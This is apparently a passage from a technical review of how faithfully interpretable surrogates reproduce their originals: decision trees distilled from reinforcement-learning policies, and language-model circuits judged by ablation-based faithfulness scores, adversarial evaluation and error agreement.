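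The comparison with random placement is weaker evidence than it looks, because random placement is an easy baseline to beat. The natural comparison would be to add regions wherever the surrogate's actions differ most from the teacher's, which requires no critic. The algorithm also ranks states by Q(s,a) rather than by lost reward, V(s) − Q(s,a). If the lander is already falling too fast to save, every action has a low value, so the algorithm prioritizes that state even though a new region there cannot help. Ranking by lost reward would ignore such states.

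### A tree that controls a power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, weighted states by line load instead of action values. Their teacher was a PPO network that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They kept only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, which amounts to giving those states a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 much larger trees.

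The single tree chose the teacher's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of the teacher's three most likely actions in 99.9%. Dmitruka and Freivalds then tested each controller on the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each.

| Controller | Agreement with teacher's first choice | Episodes completed | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 | 1,821 |
| Teacher | – | 37 | 4,530 |
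| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 | 5,581 |

The tree disagreed with its teacher in more than a fifth of the test states and still kept the grid running longer than the teacher did. The forest disagreed much more often than the tree but performed almost identically, so the extra disagreements hardly mattered. The agreement rates would not have helped anyone choose between the two or predict that both would outperform the teacher.

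It is not clear that the filter caused the improvement. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not fit a tree to unfiltered data, and they give two other possible explanations. The teacher had not fully converged and chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Trees may also be well suited to the on-off variables that describe how a grid is connected. Having the teacher always take its most likely action would test the effect of randomness.

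Another missing baseline is a controller that only ever takes one action. The tree's largest leaf covers 89.6% of the samples, and its action is to reconfigure a single substation. That action alone may account for much of the improvement.

Average reward also misses some risks. The tree completed one episode in which it briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads that an operator might not accept.

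### High agreement with poor play

Two studies of Atari and lunar-lander policies give more examples of agreement and performance diverging, although neither weights disagreements. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributes to the teacher's choice of action. They grouped states with similar contributions, chose points on the boundaries between groups, and recorded the teacher's action at each. They fitted simple surrogates to these actions. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of features into action probabilities, agreed with its teacher 82.9% of the time but played badly. In *Road Runner*, a decision tree agreed with its teacher only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly more than the teacher.

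Those two figures come from different games, teachers and kinds of surrogate, so something other than the agreement rate could explain the contrast. The surrogates also had very little data. With nine possible actions, *Ms. Pac-Man* yielded only 36 boundary points. The method chooses these points because the teacher seems close to switching between actions there. If that is because two actions are about equally good, the method concentrates on states where a mistake does little harm, which is the opposite of what VIPER does.

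*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the boundary points and fitted surrogates to all the states the teacher visited. It allows a better comparison because two of its surrogates copied the same teacher, a deep Q-network landing a simulated spacecraft.

| Surrogate | Agreement rate | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

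The surrogate with the lower agreement rate earned more than four times as much as the other. The teacher was weak, which made it easier to beat and inflated the percentages. With a stronger PPO teacher, the logistic regression kept 99.1% of its return and the tree kept 81.8%.

*ReShap* also includes a *Ms. Pac-Man* teacher that always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it trivially and agreement was uninformative. Qian and colleagues concluded that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is sensible for a surrogate that will replace its teacher, but return does not show which disagreements caused a loss.

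### Agreement in safety checks

The agreement rate remains the standard measure of fidelity even where safety is the main concern. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied networks that control teams of simulated drones into decision trees. They then used a program called a model checker to calculate the probability of collisions and other events under the trees. They weighted all disagreements equally when fitting the trees, and they report fidelity as an agreement rate of 97.9%.

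They also showed that that figure guarantees little. If a tree disagrees with the network in a fraction ε of states and an episode lasts H steps, the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus H × ε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the second term is 4.2, so the bound is useless because it exceeds 1.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The collision probability was 0.2%, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. The probability of capturing every target differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. They also found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where another drone was within two cells. The agreement rate leaves out this useful information, though the 7% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all states in which drones are that close.

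Weighting can make such guarantees much tighter. Garrido-Merchán used a puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate every value exactly, and compared two upper limits on the reward a surrogate loses. One depends only on the disagreement rate. With his discount factor of 0.99, it reaches the largest possible loss once the surrogate disagrees 1% of the time. The other weights each disagreement by the advantage of the teacher's action. This weighted limit was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700 and was meaningful in all 15 repetitions. Consequence weights can therefore help in judging a finished surrogate even if training with them does not improve it.

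### When weighting should help

Weighting should help most when the surrogate is too small to copy its teacher fully, as in the 2018 Pong experiment. A tree that matches its teacher in every state minimises both the weighted and unweighted losses. However, weighting cannot give a tree tests that it lacks, so it would not have fixed a failure that Garrido-Merchán found. His trees used absolute grid coordinates and earned nothing when he moved them from an 8 × 8 maze to other sizes, whereas rules about objects and directions still worked.

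Mistakes also have to be more harmful in some states than in others. If they are all about equally harmful, the weights are nearly equal and have almost no effect. Weighting can help most when there are a few critical states among many harmless ones, but it also makes the data noisier in that case. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 states have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then equivalent to about 392 equally weighted states. A tree fitted to so little data may memorise the critical states it has seen and fail on similar ones. Collecting more critical states is safer than giving a few of them very large weights.

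The third requirement, and the hardest to check, is accurate action values. Values from a half-trained network or from log-probabilities can make a small tree prioritize fitting the wrong states, and equal weights are safer in that case. If the return itself can be calculated, weights may be unnecessary. Garrido-Merchán's program edits its rules one at a time and keeps only the edits that raise the exact return. It reached the best possible return in every repetition, but few environments are small enough for the exact return to be calculated.

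All of these results concern surrogates used as replacements for the network. None shows that a weighted tree helps people understand the network better. *ReShap* included a study with 50 participants, but it asked them to work out what the tree would do and scored their answers against the tree instead of the original policy.

Even for replacements, the disagreement over Pong is unresolved. An experiment could settle it by extracting trees from one well-trained Q-network in all eight combinations of three choices: with or without weights, with single-feature or two-feature tests, and with a limit on either depth or number of leaves. Kohler and colleagues report that each extraction takes only a few minutes.

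## What do average circuit scores hide?

Researchers who extract a game-playing policy can check how much reward each mistake loses. A language model completing a sentence earns no reward, so circuit researchers usually measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, averaged over many prompts. A circuit can score well on average and still be far off on many prompts. The score also depends heavily on what researchers do with the parts of the model outside the circuit.

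### Testing a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, searched for the circuit behind one skill of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. A person could do it by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, together follow roughly the same procedure. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

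They measure performance by logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 prompts the full model averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The test of the circuit then has three steps:

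1. Run the model on prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and record each head's average activity.
2. Run the model on ordinary IOI prompts, but replace the activity of every head outside the circuit with its recorded average.
3. Average the resulting logit differences and compare the result with the full model's.

The circuit alone averaged 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. A simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, but Wang and colleagues used it only as a baseline. It left out backup heads that take over when others fail, so when they removed more heads, the full model kept working much better than this circuit did. Even their preferred circuit sometimes differed sharply from the model. They searched for the most revealing combinations of heads to remove and found some that left the two 3.09 apart, nearly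 as much as the full model's original score.

Later studies often subtract a baseline before comparing. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one, which differs in a detail that changes the answer. The model's effect is how much its score changes between the two prompts. The circuit's effect is the same change when everything outside the circuit stays as it was on the corrupted prompt. Then

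normalised faithfulness = circuit's effect ÷ model's effect,

and unfaithfulness is the distance of this ratio from 1. Suppose the score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". When "The key on the table" becomes "The keys on the table", the model's score rises from −1 to 3 and the circuit's from −1 to 2. The effects are 4 and 3, so faithfulness is 0.75 and unfaithfulness 0.25. A circuit that recovers nothing has a faithfulness of 0, and one that overshoots the model has a faithfulness above 1.

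### What replaces the missing parts

Researchers cannot simply leave out the rest of the model, because later components expect some input from it. They have three main ways to replace a component's output:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to whatever the component produced on another prompt.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that zero ablation and resample ablation can give opposite results for the same circuit. Suppose the model relies on a component that outputs the same non-zero value on every prompt in the task. Zero ablation removes that value, so a circuit without the component fails. Resample ablation replaces the value with an identical one from another prompt, so the same circuit still works.

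*Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post, describes an attention head that seemed to control one of a model's internal features. Zero ablation of the head cut the feature's activity by 57%, but mean ablation raised it by 7%.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each combined these choices differently. They then retested the IOI circuit, and their forum summary of the same title gives the size of the largest change.

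| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| None (original test) | 87% |
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Close to 150% |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the replacement averages | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

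The first change is the most troubling because it fits the original claim better. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they removed only whole heads, which left many connections outside the circuit in place. Without those connections, the circuit favours the right name much more strongly than the full model does. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies still keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

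Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. The circuit kept 22% of the original logit difference, with a spread of 64 percentage points. He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but concluded that many other paths matter too.

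Resampling can even reduce a score to zero. Miller and colleagues retested a circuit that names a famous athlete's sport in a larger model, Pythia 2.8B. With resample ablation, the circuit never ranked the right sport first. The replacement activity always came from an athlete in a different sport, so it pushed the model towards that sport as well as removing information. This doesn't refute the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit.

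Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include the parts that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to pick the right name when the model is already going to output one. Their evidence comes from tiny models built from short programs, where researchers know what every part does. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuits in these models but resample ablation to search for them, and its three search methods did fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both and ablated connections throughout, all three methods found the correct circuits perfectly.

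That defence works only if researchers choose the ablation to suit their question and report it. It also doesn't cover details that nobody would consider part of the question, such as how many prompts go into a replacement average. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% by averaging over only about four prompts, and larger samples gave higher scores.

### How errors cancel

Even with a fixed ablation method, an average can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose we test a circuit on two IOI prompts.

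| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 4 | 200% |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The circuit's logit difference is off by 2 on both prompts, but its average faithfulness is perfect because the errors cancel. On the first prompt, the model assigns the right name about 7 times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit assigns it about 55 times. On the second prompt, the ratio is about 55 for the model and 7 for the circuit.

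This circuit favours the right name on both prompts. If its logit differences were −1 and 7, it would favour the wrong name on the first prompt, but the average would still be 3 and the score 100%. The general formula for disagreement avoids this problem because it measures the distance between model and circuit on each input before averaging. The usual faithfulness score compares only the averages, so it can understate the average error but can't overstate it.

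Averaging the percentages can also hide variation between prompts, since a prompt at 150% and another at 50% average to 100%. In the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points and that a few prompts scored over 10,000%. They concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

Counting correct answers can hide disagreements too. A circuit that completes descriptions of Python functions was reportedly right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. With those scores, the two could give the same answer on as few as 14% of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the circuit's choice with the model's, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong.

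*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) also reports the disagreement rate between circuit and model. Errors cannot cancel in this measure, but it would be zero in the table above because the circuit favours the right name on both prompts. The rate also depends on the choice of ablation. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an automatic search method produced a circuit that disagreed with the model on 19% of prompts when the method used a single average as the replacement, and on 41% when it used a separate average for each word position.

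The older kind of average is still common. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) counts a circuit as fully faithful when it recovers the model's mean outcome. CPR and CMD, the usual summaries of faithfulness across circuit sizes, are computed from the same kind of score.

### The worst of a million pairs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuits fail most badly. They tested the IOI circuit and two others. The docstring circuit is the one that completes descriptions of Python functions, in a four-layer model. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, continues sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.

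For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the full model on the clean prompt, then ran it again with everything outside the circuit replaced by its activity on the corrupted prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the two outputs. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different pairs cannot cancel each other.

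Mixing the prompts freely made the test harsher than the tests the circuits had originally passed. In the original IOI pairs, for example, the clean and corrupted prompts mention the same place and object. So uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with a million pairs matched in the original way.

| Task | Pairs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
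| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of one answer, a KL divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means about 0.6%.

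Mixing the pairs raised the mean for IOI almost ninefold. In defense of mixing, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published explanation does not involve the place or the object, so changing them outside the circuit should not matter. This fairly tests the claim that the circuit does the task alone. However, Wang and colleagues chose their heads for their effect on the logit difference between two names, whereas KL divergence covers every possible next word. A circuit can therefore score worse for getting the probability of "the" or "them" wrong, which it was never meant to explain.

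Some of the mixed results are also hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. One pair has a divergence of 13.50, yet the model and the circuit both have "Allison" as their top answer. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so its top answer always has a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. Even at that minimum, the error on "Allison" could contribute only about 11 to the divergence. The original pairs are therefore safer evidence, although they make the circuits look better on average.

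The original pairs also show more clearly what the average hides, because their maximum for IOI is about 15 times the mean, compared with less than 3 times the mean in the mixed pairs. On ten of the worst original pairs, the circuit made the same mistake every time by repeating the giver's name. For a prompt in which Jacob gives a necklace, the model answered "Stephen" and the circuit answered "Jacob", so someone who trusted the circuit would expect the model to write that Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob.

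Two romantic objects, kisses and necklaces, appeared in seven of those ten failures, although the dataset has eight objects. They also appeared in six of the ten worst mixed pairs, but all four kisses came from a single prompt about Erica and Justin, and the worst pair involved a basketball. Grouping all the mixed pairs by object gives better evidence, since it showed that kisses and necklaces did especially badly at the highest percentiles. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts, but they did not identify those parts. If they are right, an average over mostly unromantic prompts would give little sign that anything was missing.

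In the docstring task, by contrast, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit answered "file", which did not appear in the clean prompt. The wrong answer came from the replacement activity, so components outside the circuit can strongly affect the output. But it's hard to tell from this how much they contribute when the model runs normally. With the original pairs, when the circuit was wrong, it usually repeated a parameter that the description had already covered.

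### Large distances and small consequences

A large KL divergence is not necessarily a serious error. In the greater-than results, all ten of the worst mixed pairs had a divergence above 5, but the circuit's top answer matched the model's each time. For the dispute that began in 1694, that answer was 95.

The worst pairs did badly because the clean prompt contained a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five acceptable endings, while the corrupted prompt contained a year ending in 01, which allows almost all of them. Replacing activity with activity from the corrupted prompt would spread the circuit's probability over more years. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know the model's most likely answer, but it might matter to someone who samples from the circuit's probabilities. In three of the ten cases, the circuit's third choice was 50, which is not a valid ending after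 94.

In the original pairs the distances were much smaller, at most 0.60, but the model and the circuit had different top answers in six of the ten worst cases. For a period beginning in 1520, for example, the model's top answer was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both endings make the second year later than the first, so the difference is harmless if that is all that matters, but it would matter to someone trying to predict the exact year the model will write.

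The top answer stayed the same at some large divergences and changed at some small ones, and a changed answer could still be acceptable. By contrast, in its worst errors on the original pairs, the IOI circuit gave the wrong person's name. Ranking cases by KL divergence helps find ones to examine, but someone still has to read the answers and decide which changes matter.

### Dividing by almost nothing

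Wu and colleagues argue that the large variation in faithfulness between individual prompts is "largely benign". Normalised faithfulness divides by the model's effect, so it can become very large when that effect is close to zero.

| Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

In the first row, faithfulness is 1.05 ÷ 0.05 = 21, so unfaithfulness is 20. The second row has the same gap, but its unfaithfulness is 100 times lower. The third row has three times the gap of the first, but its unfaithfulness is also far lower.

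Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task. They built a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit had to fit more than one prompt. Unfaithfulness still reached about 20 on one prompt while staying low on most. The highest scores were generally on prompts where the model's effect was near zero, and the raw gap between model and circuit tended to be smaller on those prompts.

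The pattern mostly held for IOI and greater-than too, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. Greater-than was a partial exception because the raw gap first grew with the model's effect and then shrank, so Wu and colleagues left out the upper 30% of the range of effects when they calculated that correlation. They argue that this doesn't affect the main point, because prompts with small effects still didn't have large gaps.

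They also suggest why circuits do relatively badly on these prompts. When the model's effect is small, its most important connections contribute much less than usual, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly less. A circuit of a fixed size, built from the most important connections, therefore captures a smaller share of the total effect, though that effect is very small to begin with.

A good score on a single prompt can be equally misleading. For the prompt that reached 20, a circuit with just 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but some larger circuits reached about 80, so the small circuit probably matched the model by coincidence.

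Near-zero effects can also distort averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a task on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost the same with every component ablated as with none. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the difference between those two scores. Because that difference was close to zero, resampling the 200 test prompts could change the same circuit's faithfulness by about 122 percentage points.

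This convincingly answers the most extreme of the 2024 findings. Miller and colleagues' scores for individual prompts also divide by the model's logit difference, so a model difference of 0.02 and a circuit difference of 2 produce a score of 10,000%. Wu and colleagues did not reanalyse those prompts, but near-zero denominators are the most likely cause of the outliers.

Near-zero denominators are a less likely cause of the wide spread among the middle half of the prompts. Variengien reports that the standard deviation of the full model's logit difference was around 30% of its mean, so the difference should be close to zero on very few prompts. Near-zero denominators also don't explain why the IOI score changes with the ablation method. The original 87% is one average divided by another, and the denominator, 3.56, is far from zero.

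The argument doesn't apply to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's results, because they measured KL divergence without dividing it by the model's effect. Wu and colleagues say that using KL divergence didn't qualitatively change their conclusions, but their detailed results use differences in logits and probabilities. The listed outputs also show that at least some of the IOI failures are real. In the necklace example, the model's logit for "Stephen" was at least 3.4 higher than its logit for "Jacob", while the circuit's was at least 6.6 lower, so the circuit reversed a clear preference.

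A small gap can also mean that the circuit gives a different answer from the model. Suppose the corrupted prompt favours neither answer, so that the effect on each prompt equals the logit difference. If the model's effect is 0.05, a circuit with an effect of 1.05 gives the same answer as the model, while a circuit with an effect of −0.95 gives the other answer. The gap is 1 and unfaithfulness is 20 in both cases.

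For whole sets of prompts, Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect, because this ratio is more tolerant of errors on prompts where the effect is small. When the model's effects are all positive, the ratio is the same as an average of each prompt's faithfulness, weighted by the size of the model's effect. But errors on different prompts can cancel, so the circuit in the two-prompt example gets a perfect score. Adding up the absolute gaps between the circuit's and the model's effects, then dividing by the model's total effect, would keep the weighting and prevent the cancellation. For the two prompts, that gives (2 + 2) ÷ (2 + 4), an unfaithfulness of 0.67 instead of 0.

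Both versions weight prompts by how strongly the model responds to them, not by how much a mistake would matter. A prompt on which the model barely favours the right answer gets almost no weight, even though a small error there is enough to change the answer.

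## Should an explanation be rewarded for getting right what the model gets wrong?

A surrogate should be rewarded for avoiding the model's mistakes if it will replace the model. If it will instead be used to check the model for faults, it needs to make the same mistakes, because correcting them would hide the faults.

### A tree that repairs a fault

Bastani and colleagues measure lost reward as V(s) − Q(s, surrogate's action), which is negative whenever the surrogate's action is better than the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is a network that drives a delivery robot. At one junction the sun shines straight into the camera, and the network drives on when it should brake. The expected future reward is 4 points for driving on and 9 for braking, so a surrogate tree that brakes there has a loss of 4 − 9 = −5.

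| Tree | Where it differs from the network | Agreement rate | Sum of V − Q | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nowhere | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired | Brakes in the glare | 99% | −5 | 5 |
| Hesitant | Stops needlessly at another junction, losing 1 point | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | Brakes in the glare, but takes a wrong turn elsewhere that loses 5 points | 98% | 0 | 10 |

The sum of V − Q is the network's reward minus the tree's, so the repaired tree earns 5 points more per trip than the network and is the best replacement. But it would mislead a safety auditor into concluding that the robot brakes in glare. The hesitant tree is also wrong about one junction, but it shows the dangerous fault. The mixed tree ties with the exact copy because its repair and its wrong turn cancel out.

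Taking absolute values ranks the trees sensibly for the auditor. Setting negative losses to zero would not, because the repaired tree would then tie with the exact copy. Even absolute values may be too lenient on repairs, because a tree that hides a fault gives the auditor no reason to look for it, whereas she can discover an invented fault by running the network at that junction.

Bewley calls a surrogate that generalises better than the model "an actively bad result" for anyone trying to interpret the model, because the surrogate may obscure the model's limitations. By that standard, extracted policies that outperform their teachers are poor guides to those teachers. One example is Qian and colleagues' lunar lander policy, which earned 198.4% of its teacher's return.

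The loss turns negative only if the action values are accurate enough to reveal the teacher's mistake. A deep Q-network takes whichever action has the highest estimated value, so by its own estimates no other action is ever better. In the glare, it would estimate a higher value for driving on than for braking, so a tree that braked would be penalized. The sign problem therefore arises mainly when the values come from elsewhere, such as a simulator.

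VIPER's training weight, V(s) minus the lowest action value, is never negative, so it penalises improvements like any other departure from the teacher. But with accurate values, the weight is zero wherever the teacher takes the worst action. If the robot can only brake or drive on, the weight at the sunny junction is 4 − 4 = 0, and VIPER's resampling drops that junction from the training data. The tree then does whatever it learned to do at similar junctions, which may well be to brake. It could therefore fix the teacher's mistake by accident, without changing the weighted training score.

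### How many errors circuits reproduce

Circuits in language models can hide faults in the same way. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) separates the prompts a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces, so a different wrong answer doesn't count.

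Zhang and colleagues began with GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where it predicted the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". They tested the original hand-built circuit of 26 attention heads and circuits from three automatic methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They set up all three methods to match the model's full output distribution, with no special reward for the right answer.

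| Circuit | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resample ablation | Error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With only two names to choose from, guessing at random would reproduce half the model's errors. Under mean ablation, every circuit did worse, giving the right name on most of the prompts that the model got wrong. The manual circuit was slightly more accurate than the model, at about 99.4% compared with 99.1%. Resample ablation raised error agreement but reduced correct agreement. A third method, optimal ablation, uses constant replacement values trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. It lowered the manual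 circuit's error agreement to 10.0%.

The ordinary agreement rate gives almost no sign of this. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matches the model on

0.995 × 99,116 + 0.152 × 884 ≈ 98,620 + 134

prompts out of 100,000, or about 98.8%. A rule that always gave the right name would reproduce none of the errors and still agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, which is better than the circuit does. The usual faithfulness score, based on average logit differences, is no more help. It was 0.956 for the manual circuit, close to a perfect 1.

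### Other tasks and close calls

The gap between a circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers and its agreement with the model's errors varies by task. In the docstring task, the model picks the next argument name from 14 candidates and is wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resample ablation narrowed the gap from 41.3 percentage points to 8.2, but mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%. The EAP-IG circuit, by contrast, matched a larger share of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

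*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, and Zhang and colleagues took six tests from it. Five use multiple-choice questions from ARC, a set of school-level science questions with an easy part and a challenge part, and the sixth uses subtraction. These tests help show whether circuits miss the model's errors only because errors are rare. On the challenge questions, Google's Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

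Another possibility is that the model only slightly prefers the wrong answer when it makes an error, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the circuit's answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had about the same gap between the model's top two logits. The first four rows use mean ablation.

| Circuit | Correct agreement, all | Error agreement, all | Correct agreement, paired | Error agreement, paired |
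|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Docstring, manual | 77.1% | 35.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 54.9% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

Close calls explain little of the gap for the manual IOI circuit, which matched nearly all of the model's narrow successes and few of its narrow failures. They explain all of the gap for Llama's circuit, which was unreliable on close calls in general and did worse on the ones the model got right. Gemma's circuits for the easy questions were in between, with gaps of 15 to 21 points remaining when they had 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections. The subtraction comparison provides little evidence, since only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable partner.

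Pairing can't rule out a simple bias, though. Removing components might shift the output towards the right name by the same amount on every IOI prompt. The answers the model narrowly got right would then stay right, and those it narrowly got wrong would become right, even though the circuit had lost only a constant and not a mechanism.

### The price of reproducing more errors

An obvious remedy is to give errors more weight when choosing the circuit. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ACDC on the IOI task and gave errors half the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. With 884 errors per 100,000 prompts, the trade works out as follows:

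- Errors gained: (0.370 − 0.093) × 884 ≈ 245.
- Correct cases lost: (0.987 − 0.910) × 99,116 ≈ 7,632.
- Correct cases lost per error gained: 7,632 ÷ 245 ≈ 31.

Reweighting is therefore worthwhile only if reproducing an error matters about 31 times as much as matching a correct answer. It lowers overall agreement from about 97.9% to 90.5%. Someone investigating why the model fails might accept that loss, but someone who wants to predict the model's next answer would not.

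By a simple average of the two rates, the same change would count as an improvement, from 54% to 64%, because at this error rate the average gives each error as much weight as 112 correct answers. The break-even point also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were wrong 35% of the time, as in the docstring task, the same changes in the two rates would be a net improvement even if an error counted for only about half as much as a correct answer.

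Finding more errors worked slightly better than giving the existing ones more weight. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC on 500 errors and 500 correct answers, the resulting circuit agreed with the model on 44.2% of errors and 91.4% of correct answers, which lowers the break-even weight to about 23.

Some of the other remedies reproduced errors without explaining them. One took the replacement activity from prompts that the model gets wrong. This raised error agreement on IOI, but adding a constant to the logit of the giver's name reproduced at least as many errors. Adjusting a circuit to match the model's error rate didn't reliably make it wrong on the same prompts.

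### Adding the missing components

A larger circuit did much better. Zhang and colleagues started from the manual IOI circuit and searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised any fall in correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. It ended with 63 additions, and they tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

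| | Manual circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced | 32 (14.2%) | 169 (75.1%) |
| Correct agreement | 99.34% | 98.93% |

The extended circuit matches 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, so it agrees with the model more often overall, even if errors and correct answers count equally. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, about twice the earlier drop. If the gain in errors held up there, matching an error would have to count for about 1.6 correct answers for the extended circuit to be preferable, still far below 31.

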